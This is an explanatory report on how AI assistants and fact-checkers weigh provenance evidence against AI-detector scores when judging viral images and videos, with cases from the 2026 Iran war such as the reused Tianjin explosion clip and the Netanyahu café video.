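# How AI assistants should weigh provenance evidence and detector scores when judging viral media

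## What an assistant is asked when someone asks "is this real?"

Media verification means checking whether a photograph, video or sound recording is what the person sharing it claims. News agencies and fact-checking organisations do this professionally. Members of the public now also use AI assistants for it, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, and Grok, which replies in threads on the social network X. A user uploads a picture, or tags the assistant under a post, and asks, "is this real?"

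An assistant has two main kinds of evidence, provenance and detector scores. Provenance evidence concerns where a file came from and what has happened to it since: earlier copies, the account that uploaded it, its metadata, and any signed record of how it was made and edited. A detector is a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that examines the file's content and scores how likely it is that AI made or edited it. The two can disagree, and people can fake or defeat both. They also help answer different questions, and "is this real?" combines several.

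### How often people ask

Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots, and roughly one in four use them every day. Using them for news is much less common. In the survey behind the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide in a year, and 33% of those users had asked a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. That is roughly 3% of everyone surveyed, and judging a source is related to judging a picture but is a different task.

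The public record on X is more relevant. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sorted 169,137 prompts that users sent to Grok between March and May 2025 and classed 17.8% of them as requests for verification, with "Is this real?" among the typical wordings. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) has the newest count. Its 10% random sample of fact-checking queries to Grok from January and February 2026 contained 47,899 queries, which implies nearly half a million over the two months. It also cites an earlier count of 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025.

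In the 2026 sample, 89.8% of the answered queries disputed a factual claim, and only 5% asked whether an image or video was authentic. The 5% is probably too low, because Wack and Warren searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this" but not "is this real", which people would likely type under a suspicious photo.

Google's image generators embed a hidden signal, the SynthID watermark, in the pictures they produce, and users can ask Gemini to look for it. Google reported 50 million of these checks by its developer conference in May 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio*. The figure is Google's own and counts checks rather than people, but it suggests that specialists are no longer the only ones who ask a machine about a picture.

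### Three questions in one

The origin question is whether AI made or altered the file. The caption question is whether the file shows the place, date and people described in the post. The event question is whether the event described in the post happened, regardless of what the file shows.

Researchers now insist on keeping such questions separate. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) organised their review of the technical literature, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, around single, bounded claims, because two methods can both "verify" an image while supporting quite different conclusions. They distinguish origin, factual truth, attribution (who or what produced the file) and authorisation (whether the people in it, or the owners of the material, agreed to its use). They point out that even a valid signed record of a file's history does not establish that the event in the picture occurred;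 a camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene.

"Is this real?" can have different answers for a video's footage and its caption. On 12 August 2015, explosions destroyed a chemical warehouse in the port of Tianjin, China. An eyewitness, Dan van Duren, filmed them, and the BBC put the footage on its YouTube channel two days later. On 1 March 2026, in the first days of the US-Israeli war with Iran, an X account posted the footage with the words "THIS IS TEL AVIV. THANK YOU IRAN!" Weyand (2026) debunked the post the next day in *These videos don’t show US strikes in Iran and counterattacks*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. A day later, on 3 March, a Facebook page presented the clip as a new generation of Iranian missiles hitting Israel, in a post that drew more than 125,000 views.

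*Decade-old video from China shared as Iran's missile attack on Israel* (Tabassum, 2026) describes how the fact-checking group Dismislab traced the video. The group ran a reverse image search, which finds web pages with the same or similar pictures, on keyframes (representative stills) from the video. The search led to the BBC upload, which contains the identical footage at 1 minute 5 seconds.

A flawless detector would have correctly classified the clip as "not AI", and a user who wanted to know whether Tel Aviv was burning would have come away more convinced that it was. Better detectors can't fix this because the error is in the caption, not the pixels. Such material is usually called miscaptioned media, meaning authentic footage with a false date, place or event attached.

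The same clip of an explosion in China has repeatedly been passed off as footage of other events. Chowdhury (2025), in *Old Video Of Explosion In China Shared As Iran's Nuclear Attack*, found it presented as a nuclear strike on Israel in June 2025. The British charity Full Fact has seen it presented as footage from Ukraine, from Tel Aviv and, in *Old clip of warehouse explosion in China shared as US airstrike*, of an American airstrike on the Iranian city of Bushehr. The Bushehr version is the most instructive because there had been recent reports of US strikes on the city. Someone who checked only whether the event happened would have found those reports and reasonably but wrongly accepted the video.

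PolitiFact (2026) describes two other cases from the same war. An X account wrongly called a New York Times photograph of a huge crowd in Tehran AI-generated. A video supposedly showed the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln sinking, but the lines on the ship do not match those of the real carrier.

| Item and claim | Origin: AI-made? | Caption: correct? | Event: did it happen? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
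| Tianjin clip as a US strike on Bushehr | No | No | Yes, according to news reports | Full Fact |
| Three clips of strikes on Iranian bases in June 2025 | Yes | No | Yes, Israel did strike Iran that month | Weyand |
| Crowd in Tehran after the naming of a new supreme leader | No | Yes | Yes | PolitiFact |
| Sinking of the USS Abraham Lincoln | Very probably | No | No credible report of it | PolitiFact |

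The clips of the Iranian bases came from a compilation that also included a fourth, genuine clip, which Iranian state television had aired after an Israeli strike in June 2025. By March 2026 the whole compilation was circulating as footage of the new attacks. Even the question of origin has no single answer for a file like this, so an assistant that calls the whole compilation "AI-generated" or "real" is wrong about part of it.

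### Looking closely

Most people who doubt a picture look at it more closely. *Can You Identify AI Content?* (O'Rourke, 2026) reports a CNET survey of US adults on social media in which 60% said they check for visual cues such as odd shadows or distorted hands. Only 25% said they search for the picture elsewhere, and 5% said they use a detection tool.

How well people can spot AI images by eye depends heavily on the pictures. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) had 165 people sort images into real and AI-made, 20 at a time, from a pool of 120 difficult ones. They averaged 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They did slightly better on real photographs (56%) than on AI images (52%), and people who spent longer on a picture did better. Pavão deliberately made the test hard by running each prompt through the image generator Midjourney several times and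 selecting the most realistic results by hand.

By contrast, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 adults on portraits from two generators available in July 2025 and found an average accuracy of 85%. In a later analysis of nearly the same participants, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy fell steeply with age, from 88.5% for people in their twenties to 65.9% for people in their sixties.

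The two results don't really conflict. Someone who wants to deceive will pick the most convincing of several attempts, as Pavão did, so the 54% is probably the better guide to deliberate fakes, and the 85% to AI portraits that nobody selected so carefully. We can't infer much from either result about video or pictures without faces. Even a person who could spot every AI artefact would have the same limitation as the detector, because after studying the Tianjin clip frame by frame, they could conclude only that a camera filmed it.

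### Tracing the file and scoring its content

Jia and colleagues describe a media item as having three parts: the payload (the pixels and sound), the records attached to it or recoverable from it, and the context in which a reviewer encounters it. The reviewer does not directly see the item's history, which is the sequence of operations that produced and circulated it.

Scoring uses the payload alone. A detector receives the file and returns a number, or a label, for how far the content resembles the AI-made material it learned from. It never receives the caption, so its output cannot depend on whether the caption is true. Its great merit is that it always returns something, even for a file that arrives with no records and no known past, and Jia and colleagues consider it most useful in just that situation. (How often the number is wrong varies widely with the detector and the material.)

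Tracing uses all three parts to reconstruct the history. The payload serves as a search query, the records may name a camera or an editing program, and the context supplies an account, a date and a claim to test. Tracing might find, for instance, that the BBC published this footage on 14 August 2015 and said it came from Tianjin. That settles the caption question and nearly settles the origin question, since nobody in 2015 had a video generator that could have made the clip. But tracing may find nothing, because an image made an hour ago has no earlier copies, whether it is real or fake.

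The event question also requires corroboration, meaning independent material that shows the same event, and neither route provides that. PolitiFact notes that if the aircraft carrier had really sunk, there would have been many witnesses, some with phones.

Existing assistants combine these routes, and their answers do not always make this clear. According to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, when a user asks Gemini "Is this AI-generated?", it checks for the SynthID watermark and then adds its own reasoning. The watermark check does not fit either route exactly, because it reads a signal that the generator embedded on purpose, but it too addresses only the origin question.

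### What a verdict of "AI" is worth

Any test for AI-made media can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an authentic item that the test flags as AI-made, and a false negative is an AI-made or AI-edited item that the test passes as authentic. The false-positive rate is the share of authentic items that the test flags. People easily confuse it with the share of flagged items that are authentic.

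Kim and colleagues showed 66 real portraits and 132 AI-made ones, one at a time, to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from July 2026, and asked for a verdict on each. The model identified all 132 AI images but also labeled 15 of the 66 real photographs as AI, a false-positive rate of 22.7%. Of its 147 "AI" verdicts, 132 (90%) were correct.

That 90% applies to the test, in which two out of three portraits were AI-made. If only 100 of 1,000 portraits from a feed were AI-made, the model would, at the same error rates, flag all 100 and about 205 of the 900 real ones. An "AI" verdict would then be right only about a third of the time because of the lower prior probability, which is how likely an item was to be AI-made before anyone tested it.

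The likelihood ratio separates the part that belongs to the test from the part that belongs to the world. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Here an "AI" verdict has a probability of 100% for an AI image and 22.7% for a real one, so the ratio is 100 / 22.7, or about 4.4. To use it, write the prior as odds and multiply:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

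In the imagined feed, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 4.4 gives 4.4 to 9, or roughly 1 to 2. That is a probability of about one third, as in the count above.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same experiment, made the opposite trade. Its published scores correspond to about 115 of the 132 AI images caught and a single false positive. The likelihood ratio of its "AI" verdict is then somewhere near 57, and in the imagined feed about 86% of its flags would be right, even though it misses more fakes. (One false positive in 66 is a flimsy basis for a rate, so the 57 could easily be half that or double.)

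The prior is hard to set in practice because nobody knows what share of the pictures people ask about are AI-made. Government Technology's *How likely are Americans to assume online content is fake/AI-generated?* reports a YouGov survey in which people unsure about something online were six times likelier to assume it was fake than real. Yet of the doubted posts that Grok rated true or false for the users Wack and Warren studied, it rated 51.4% true. These are Grok's own judgments, mostly about statements, so they can't simply be used as a prior for images, but they do suggest that a user's suspicion is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

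The same arithmetic explains the Tianjin clip. It would be camera footage whether it showed Tel Aviv in 2026 or Tianjin in 2015, so a "not AI" result is about equally probable either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the odds between the two barely change. The result feels like progress because it rules out a third possibility, that AI made the clip. A copy on the BBC's channel from August 2015, however, is to be expected if the clip shows Tianjin and nearly impossible if it shows a war that began more than ten years later.

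## How fact-checkers order their evidence

Journalists and human rights investigators were tracing and examining suspect files before AI image generators became common, and several organisations have published the order in which they work. *Verifying Online Information* (Urbani, 2020) is a short manual of the five checks that the training organisation First Draft taught journalists. Mike Caulfield, who worked on web literacy at Washington State University Vancouver, devised four "moves" for students, known as SIFT, and explained them in *SIFT (The Four Moves)* (2019). The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), is for investigators whose findings may end up in court. Amnesty International has a checklist of eight questions, which the training site Advocacy Assembly teaches.

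Two newer guides deal with AI directly. Alex Mahadevan wrote one for the Poynter Institute in 2026, and the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) republished it. Henk van Ess, a Dutch specialist in online research, wrote the other, a guide to detecting AI-generated content, for GIJN.

| Procedure | Order of work | Place of detectors |
|---|---|---|
| First Draft | Provenance (is this the original?), source (who captured it?), date, location, motivation | None of the five checks |
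| SIFT (Caulfield) | Stop; investigate the source; find better coverage; trace the item to its original context | None |
| Berkeley Protocol (OHCHR) | Source, file and content, compared with one another | Forensic examination of the file is optional |
| Amnesty checklist (Advocacy Assembly) | Original? Uploader? When? Where? Corroboration? Motive? Conclusions? Self-care? | None of the eight questions |
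| Mahadevan (GIJN) | First appearance, time, place, technology, behaviour, physics, a gut check, then tools | After the questions; use several and compare them |
| Van Ess (GIJN) | Seven kinds of AI trace, each with a 30-second, a five-minute and a deep version | Within the first 30 seconds, as a trigger for more research |

### Why the original comes first

First Draft calls provenance "the most important check in the verification process" and tells journalists to always run it first. It uses the word more narrowly than this report does. Its provenance check covers only whether the item is the original, and it treats the uploader and the date as separate checks.

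Its reason is that the other answers depend on this one. Suppose an eyewitness in Cairo films an event and sends the video to a friend in Paris, who posts it. Someone who mistakes the Paris post for the original will investigate the friend, find that the friend was nowhere near the event, and perhaps reject a genuine video. The post's timestamp is also misleading, since it records when the video was uploaded, not when it was filmed.

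First Draft puts the question of whether the event happened at all before all five checks. Before working out who filmed a video of long queues at Chicago's O'Hare airport, a journalist should find out whether anyone is reporting trouble there. If nobody is, this saves a lot of time. If someone is, that proves little about the video. People passed off the old Tianjin clip as footage of an American strike on Bushehr that really happened.

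OHCHR is more cautious about whether a search can find the original. It tells investigators to write "first copy found online" rather than "first copy online", because someone may have deleted the original, or shared it by email or in a private group before it appeared in public. It also says investigators usually don't need the author's name, since they can authenticate an item in other ways.

Caulfield has a different reason for tracing. The web strips material of its context, and all four of his moves are ways to restore it. The third move allows the reader to abandon the item. If the Save the Koalas Foundation announces that koalas are extinct, there may be no point in investigating the foundation, because it is quicker to find the best source on koalas. Similarly, a user can often get a good answer to the event question about a viral picture without verifying the picture.

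That shortcut works only when good coverage exists. The method's project page, *SIFT*, lists research showing that a naive search can strengthen people's belief in a false claim when they hit a "data void", a subject on which searches return mostly low-quality sources. It also cites a 2025 classroom study by Pimentel, Richey and colleagues, in which pupils aged about 12 to 14 barely improved after training in how to evaluate sources, or became more sceptical of all news, true and false. An assistant that searches the web for a user can also encounter a data void, particularly in the first hours after an event.

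### A working order rather than a ranking

First Draft's list comes closest to a ranking, but it ranks the checks by when to do them and how much else depends on them, not by which evidence to trust more when two pieces conflict. First Draft also describes verification as a "fluid process", in which progress on one check may help with another.

In its one-page photo guide, First Draft (2017) grades the answers to five questions about an eyewitness photograph in traffic-light colours, because journalists can rarely be fully confident about every aspect of one. For originality, the worst result is that an identical photo was online before the event, and the best is that the photographer sent the picture directly and the journalist has spoken to them. The middle grade applies when no other version turns up and basic checks of shadows and reflections suggest no manipulation. Examining the pixels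 is therefore a fallback for when tracing has found nothing, and it counts for less than a conversation with the photographer. The guide has no formula for adding the five grades together.

OHCHR explicitly avoids a ranking and says investigators should look at the source, the file and the content "collectively" and compare them for consistency. They "may find it appropriate" to send a file for forensic examination, and if a platform has stripped the metadata, they should verify the item in other ways. Caulfield designed SIFT to replace the long checklists that libraries used to teach. The project page quotes his advice to "try doing these couple of things first, see what you find, then think."

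First Draft, Caulfield and OHCHR all wrote between 2017 and 2020, when an amateur couldn't yet make a convincing news photograph by typing a sentence. Their order of work shows that tracing is useful, but they had no reason to compare it with a modern AI detector. The absence of detectors from their procedures therefore isn't evidence that they considered and rejected them.

People who made the comparison mostly kept the old order. Shirin anlen and Raquel Vázquez Llorente, of the human rights organisation WITNESS, tried a set of online detectors in February 2024. In GIJN's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year*, they call detectors a possible starting point alongside reverse image search and geolocation (working out from visible landmarks where a picture was taken), and warn against treating them as a one-stop solution. One reason they give is that, except for audio, most misleading material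 online is authentic footage with the wrong date or place, or images edited with software that has been around for years. AI detectors are of little use against either.

That reason has probably weakened since. Five days into the Iran war, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify said the conflict might already have set a record for AI-made images and videos going viral, according to *AI on the frontlines* from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters.

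Van Ess reverses the order and runs a detector first. He starts from the problem that traditional fact-checking takes hours or days, while a fake takes minutes to make. To demonstrate this, he faked a political scandal, including news anchors and protest footage, in 28 minutes for eight dollars. In his 30-second check, he uploads the file to a tool that estimates the probability of forgery, and researches further if the figure is 70% or higher. His five-minute check adds a second detector and a look at the metadata. He traces the item's complete distribution history only in the deep check, which is for high-stakes stories. Yet in Mahadevan's guide, van Ess tells reporters to ask questions before using any tool, and the first question on his list is "Where did this first appear?"

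The two pieces of advice are compatible if reporters use the early score only to decide how much more work to do. A reporter with 50 clips and one hour can sensibly start with the clip that scores 90%. However, a 70% threshold gives the reporter no reason to look further at a clip that scores 5%, and a newsroom that used the score as a filter would have let the Tianjin footage through.

### What newsrooms do

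The EBU's account of the first week of the Iran war shows member broadcasters choosing methods to suit each item. They used satellite images, Farsi signs on nearby buildings, and eyewitness videos to confirm the site of a deadly attack on a school in Minab. When the Iranian embassy in Austria published a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag, the Spanish broadcaster RTVE used Google's SynthID tool to confirm that Google's AI had made it. RTVE probably had nothing to trace in that case.

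When RTVE and other outlets published a genuine photograph of the school attack, users accused them of publishing a fake and asked Grok to check. Grok wrongly replied that the image was old and kept calling the media reports a hoax for hours. This error was about provenance and involved no detector, which shows that tracing an image is reliable only if the match is correct.

*FAKE Photo Shows Netanyahu In Front Of Whiteboard Plan Involving "SPAIN"* (October 2026), from the American fact-checking site Lead Stories, opens with an online tool's result indicating that OpenAI's software generated the image. It then adds that the site found no matching reports from established news outlets. The article may not follow the order in which the fact-checkers worked, but leading with the tool is reasonable for an AI-made image with no history. The missing coverage is useful supporting evidence because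 a real photograph of a prime minister in front of apparent war plans would have been news.

When many people film the same event, newsrooms can do almost entirely without detectors. After federal officers killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, journalists at the Minnesota Star Tribune synchronised bystanders' clips on an editing timeline using the sound of each gunshot. Mahadevan reports that they also debated whether they could say the officer who shot Good had left the scene. They recognised his haircut in several videos but lost sight of him for a few frames between clips, so they left the claim out.

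Mahadevan recommends Hive, a commercial detector with a free browser extension, as "a strong first-pass tool for deadline work", but insists that no single tool is definitive. Loreben Tuquero, a PolitiFact reporter, describes turning to detection experts later in the process. If a suspect image shows no telltale signs, she sends it to researchers who develop detection methods. In both cases the detector is one input to a person's decision. Van Ess estimates the human share of visual forensics at 60 to 70%, a practitioner's rule of thumb rather than a measurement.

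The Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment at the University of Mississippi in which journalists with access to a detector verified potentially synthetic videos. Some relied too much on the detector, particularly when it agreed with their first instinct or when their other checks had been inconclusive. When it contradicted their other checks, they often became less certain and sometimes began to doubt steps they had already completed.

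There is a decent argument for running the detector late, or at least for writing down what the other checks found before looking at the score. Seeing the score first can influence how all the later evidence is judged, and the journalists relied on it most when they had little other evidence to weigh against it.

People who build or sell detectors give much the same advice. Emmanuelle Saliba verified eyewitness media at NBC and ABC before joining GetReal, a detection company that the digital forensics researcher Hany Farid co-founded. In CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025), she calls GetReal's product one "layer of confirmation" in a broader system. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), Rawad Baroud, chief executive of the detector company ZeroGPT, says journalists should combine detector results with reverse image search,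 metadata, publication history and reporting. Van Ess designed his own detector, Image Whisperer, to report when it can't reach a conclusion.

Vendors have an interest in giving this advice, since it moves some of the blame for a wrong score to whoever relied on it. But the advice also conflicts with their marketing, such as the line CJR quotes from Hive's website, "They said it couldn't be solved. We solved it." That conflict makes the advice more believable.

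### The Netanyahu café video

In the second week of the Iran war, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. He gave a press conference by video link on 12 March 2026, and social media users claimed that a still from it showed six fingers on one hand. On 15 March he posted a video from the Sataf café on the outskirts of Jerusalem, in which he orders coffee, jokes about the rumours and holds up both hands.

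X users ran the video through Hive and posted the result, a 96.9% probability that it was AI-generated. Grok also called it a deepfake, according to *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026), a report for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM.

First Draft's opening checks were easy to complete here but didn't settle whether the video was authentic. The original was on Netanyahu's own Telegram account, so its publisher was known. But the accusation was that his own side had fabricated the video, so the accusers expected it to be there. An official account also didn't guarantee authenticity. About two weeks earlier, Netanyahu's account had posted a video in which he appeared to speak Farsi, and RTVE's fact-checkers found that the picture was real but the voice was AI-generated.

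Fact-checkers next checked the location. Reuters matched the room in the video to file images of the café (Lubell and Elwelly, 2026, *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead*). Tuquero (2026), writing for PolitiFact in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, matched the beams and a pair of shelves to those in a video that a design studio had posted in September 2025. This established that the room was real, but someone could still have started from a picture of the room and generated the rest, or filmed Netanyahu there months before.

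The date check was decisive. The café posted several of its own photos and videos of the visit that same Sunday, and Reuters used them to verify the date. They came from a different account and showed the same man in the same place on the same day. Such pictures were to be expected if the video was genuine. For the video to be fake, either the café had to be involved or someone had to produce a whole set of matching fakes and get the café to publish them. The café was not a perfect witness, since it presumably welcomed the publicity from a prime minister's visit. Reuters reported its findings on the day the video appeared.

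The expert detectors mostly agreed with that result. GetReal found no signs of AI in the picture or the sound. Three teams working with WITNESS found no significant evidence of manipulation, and attributed an anomaly around the coffee cup to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. V.S. Subrahmanian and Marco Postiglione of Northwestern University got mixed results, but their analysis showed that the date on the café's till was in 2026, not 2024 as many sceptics had said.

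Hive's score probably resulted from a slight blur in the video's background. Blachez and colleagues, who investigated the score for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, think a filter or light edit caused the blur. The WITNESS experts attributed it to portrait mode, a standard smartphone setting. Hive did not answer NewsGuard's questions, so neither explanation is certain. Under either explanation, the detector picked up processing in a real video, and people read the score as evidence that a man was dead.

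Tal Hagin, an analyst who verifies AI-generated media, told Chowdhury that he holds each claim to a proportional standard, so he requires far more proof that a video is AI-made when it appears on an official government account than when it is a random TikTok video. A single detector score of 96.9% falls well short of the standard for a government account. But without the café's own pictures, a careful verifier on 15 March would have had only a matching room, a known publisher with a motive and one alarming detector score. That evidence would have justified calling the video "probably authentic" but not "confirmed".

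## Finding the original and corroborating it

Netanyahu posted the café video on his own account, so nobody had to search for the first upload. Most viral pictures reach a verifier as a copy of a copy, with no name and no reliable date. Verifiers usually use reverse image search to look for the original.

### How a search engine recognises a picture

A search engine reduces every picture in its index to a short numerical summary, does the same to the query, and looks for indexed summaries close to the query's. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel wouldn't be useful. Platforms compress and resize uploads, so two copies of one photograph may have almost no pixels in common.

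The simplest summary is a fingerprint, also called a perceptual hash. Meta's PDQ shrinks the picture to a 64 × 64 grid of brightness values, then uses a mathematical transform to separate the grid into patterns, from broad areas of light and dark down to fine detail. It discards the fine detail and records whether each broad pattern is stronger or weaker than the median, which gives a string of 256 ones and zeros. Compression mostly damages fine detail, so a compressed copy has nearly the same string as the original. Two pictures match if their strings differ in fewer than a set number of positions.

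The other kind of summary is an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from the picture. Developers train copy-detection networks on altered versions of the same images until the embeddings of those versions are close together and the embeddings of unrelated images are far apart.

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested both kinds on an index of 98,985 images. Nearly all the methods coped with compression, resizing and colour changes, but they differed in how well they handled cropping. After a centred crop that kept 70% of the width and height, PDQ never ranked the original first, while an embedding called SSCD did so 98% of the time. PDQ also never ranked the original first after the picture was tilted by 15 degrees.

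Every method struggled with screenshots. When the researchers placed a picture inside a screenshot template, the best method found the original 18% of the time and no fingerprint found it. People often share screenshots of posts, so it is worth cropping out the frame, caption and buttons before searching.

Larger indexes also produce more false matches. If an index holds N pictures and each has a probability p of wrongly matching the query, the expected number of false matches is N × p. With p at one in ten million, the index in this test would give about 0.01 false matches per search. An index of ten billion pictures would give 1,000. A large engine therefore has to insist on closer matches, and it loses some true copies by doing so. (The test covered openly available methods, so none of these percentages applies directly to Google Lens or another commercial engine.)

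For a video, the user has to extract keyframes and search for each one separately. The browser plugin in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) includes a tool for this. The plugin also compares images with a database of fakes that fact-checkers have debunked, and a match can make the rest of the work unnecessary.

### From a match to the first upload

Search engines usually sort results by relevance, but someone tracing a picture needs them sorted by date. Automated tools may make the original harder to find. *MemeTrace* (2026), an AI agent that explains where memes come from, ranks the pages from a reverse image search by the credibility of their domains and reads only the top five. That is sensible for background on a meme, but the earliest copy of an eyewitness video may well be on an obscure account that such a ranking would put far down the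 list.

The date beside a search result can mean different things. If it is the day the search engine first found the picture on that page, the picture is at least that old. If it is the date printed on the page, the picture may be newer, since a site can add a new photograph to an old article or show it in a sidebar. Some platforms also let users backdate posts. A dated snapshot in a web archive is better evidence if it includes the picture itself.

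The next step is to follow the credits, such as a photographer's name, a logo in the corner, a "via" in the caption, or a link in a video's description. Each may lead to someone who had the file earlier. If none leads to a person who can explain how they got the file, the oldest result is only the earliest known copy.

An earlier version can also reveal what somebody cropped out or changed. In January 2026 Iranian authorities killed thousands of people in a crackdown on protests, and a picture that seemed to show people cleaning blood off a street in Iran spread widely. Full Fact's *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online* points out that an uncropped version contained shop signs with nonsensical writing. Whoever cropped the picture removed some of the best evidence against it, deliberately or not.

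A viral image can also be compared with other photographs of the same moment. In September 2026 Donald Trump posted a picture of himself looking stoic beside the Chinese leader Xi Jinping as a military aircraft passed over a welcome ceremony in Washington. Press photographers had caught him grimacing at that moment, according to AFP's *Trump's photo of Xi greeting carries signs of AI*. ntv's *Trump soll Staatsbesuchs-Foto mit KI manipuliert haben* (2026) reports that experts think somebody used AI to change his expression. Because the ceremony was real and Trump was there, the press photographs are far more informative here than a search for fakes of the event would have been.

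Comparing a file with the wrong "original" can be worse than having no original to compare it with. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, gave an AI search system a first-aid training video in which they had replaced three instructors' faces. With six rounds of searching, the system found the source video and identified all three swaps. With eight rounds, it also found an unrelated Red Cross tutorial, treated the differences between the two courses as signs of forgery, and identified only one of the swaps.

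### What a match proves

An older copy of an image can prove that a claimed date is wrong. In May 2026 people shared a picture of a vast crowd and said it showed the Unite the Kingdom march of 16 May. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* (2026) found that the picture had been online since at least February. This also ruled out another claim, that it showed a Shakira concert in Brazil on 2 May. The earlier date didn't show where the picture came from, and Full Fact needed the SynthID watermark to establish that someone had made or edited it with Google's AI.

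If the oldest copy dates from the day of the event, that is consistent with the caption but doesn't prove it. The picture could still show another place or something that never happened.

Finding the creator can settle more. In 2025 a picture appeared to show Elizaldy Co in Portugal. Co is a former Philippine lawmaker charged in a corruption case over flood-control projects, and his whereabouts were not publicly known. The picture got more than a million views. AFP's fact-checkers traced it to a web developer in the Philippines, who said he had made it "for fun" with Nano Banana, Google's image generator. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025), in *AI's blind spot*, report that he added an "AI generated" label to his post after seeing how many people were sharing it.

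An admission like this is strong evidence, though anyone can claim to have made a viral picture, including a genuine one they want to discredit. AFP also determined that Google's AI had generated the image, which fits the developer's account. A prompt or unpublished variants of the picture would be even stronger evidence, since an impostor is unlikely to have them.

If the developer had said nothing, a search that found his post would have given a name and a date but would not have shown whether the scene was real, because fabricated pictures also have a first upload. The exception is an upload older than the tools that could have faked it, such as the BBC's 2015 copy of the Tianjin explosion.

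### When there is no earlier copy

On 13 June 2025, as Israel struck Tehran, the Persian-language fact-checkers at Factnameh prepared for the usual old pictures with new captions. According to EDMO's *The first AI war*, they found none. Instead, social media was full of new, authentic footage from residents, which some users were calling fake. Reverse image search is of little use for footage this new.

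Verifiers then geolocate the picture, starting with things that don't move, such as rooflines, road markings, hills and shop signs. If signs or architecture suggest a town, they compare the picture with satellite and street-level images of it. One matching landmark is weak evidence because many towers look alike. The evidence is much stronger when several landmarks are in the right positions relative to one another and are all visible from one plausible camera position.

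AI agents now do some of this work. In a trace from *OpenVLHarness* (2026), an agent has a tentative lead to the German city of Münster and tests it with a reverse image search on one of the pictures it has found. The first result is a page about Münster's cathedral, and the second is from an organists' guild in Rochester, New York. The search tool labels both "visual matches". The label means only that the pictures look alike, so somebody still has to compare the buildings.

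As with the café video, a matched location leaves the date open. Shadows can help with that. For an upright object on flat ground, the object's height divided by the length of its shadow is the tangent of the sun's elevation. At noon by the sun, outside the tropics in the northern hemisphere, that elevation depends only on latitude and date:

elevation at noon = 90° − latitude + the sun's declination

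The sun's declination, its angle north or south of the equator, runs from about −23° in December to +23° in June. Tel Aviv lies at 32° north. On 1 March the declination is about −8°, so the noon sun is 50° above the horizon and a one-metre post casts a shadow of about 84 cm. In mid-August the shadow is only about 31 cm. A midday video with such short shadows could not be from Tel Aviv on 1 March.

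The shadows in an image usually match two dates a year, because the sun passes through nearly every declination twice. Noon shadows on 1 March, for example, match those in mid-October. More often, investigators take the date as given and use the direction of the shadows to check the time of day. Perspective and sloping ground add errors, and neither check works at night, when much footage of air strikes is filmed.

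Weather records are also better at refuting a date than at confirming one. Wet streets in an image count against the date in its caption if every nearby station recorded a dry week. Sunshine in an image of Tehran does little to confirm a particular date in June, because most June days there are sunny.

Corroboration can provide evidence that these methods can't. A second photographer's picture can show the same people and smoke from another angle, and satellite images can do the same for large events. After militants attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger, pictures circulated that appeared to show its main civilian terminal on fire. The satellite company Vantor told AFP that its images had helped confirm the pictures were fake (Taipei Times, 2026).

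Satellite images need their own sources checked, though. Deutsche Welle's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) describes manipulated and AI-made satellite images spreading during the Iran war. The Decoder's *AI generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that authentic images were becoming harder for the public to get at the same time. Visual investigators told Abu-Fadel (2026), in *When seeing is no longer believing*, that shrinking access to footage in general was making verification harder. A claim may therefore lack corroboration because access is restricted, not because the claim is false.

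### How often the search fails

Fact checks are a poor guide to how often reverse image search works. *AMMeBa* (2024), a large survey of fact checks about misleading media, found that when a fact check mentions a reverse image search, the search was almost always successful. Fact-checkers probably leave out the searches that found nothing, so the published record makes the method look better than it is.

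Direct tests give lower figures. In *Retrieval Augmented Verification for Zero-Shot Detection of Multimodal Disinformation* (2024), reverse image search returned results for about 70% of a set of news photographs, although publishers had put all of them online. That figure counts any result, whether or not it was the original. For a second collection, Remiss, the search rarely returned anything beyond automatic labels for what was in the picture, possibly because mainstream sites had never published those images.

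Kazempourradi and colleagues tested altered copies against an index that always contained the original. The best method found the original with enough confidence for only 75.5% of the copies, and PDQ did so for 49.5%. The researchers deliberately included severe alterations, so the methods should find the originals of ordinary reposts more often.

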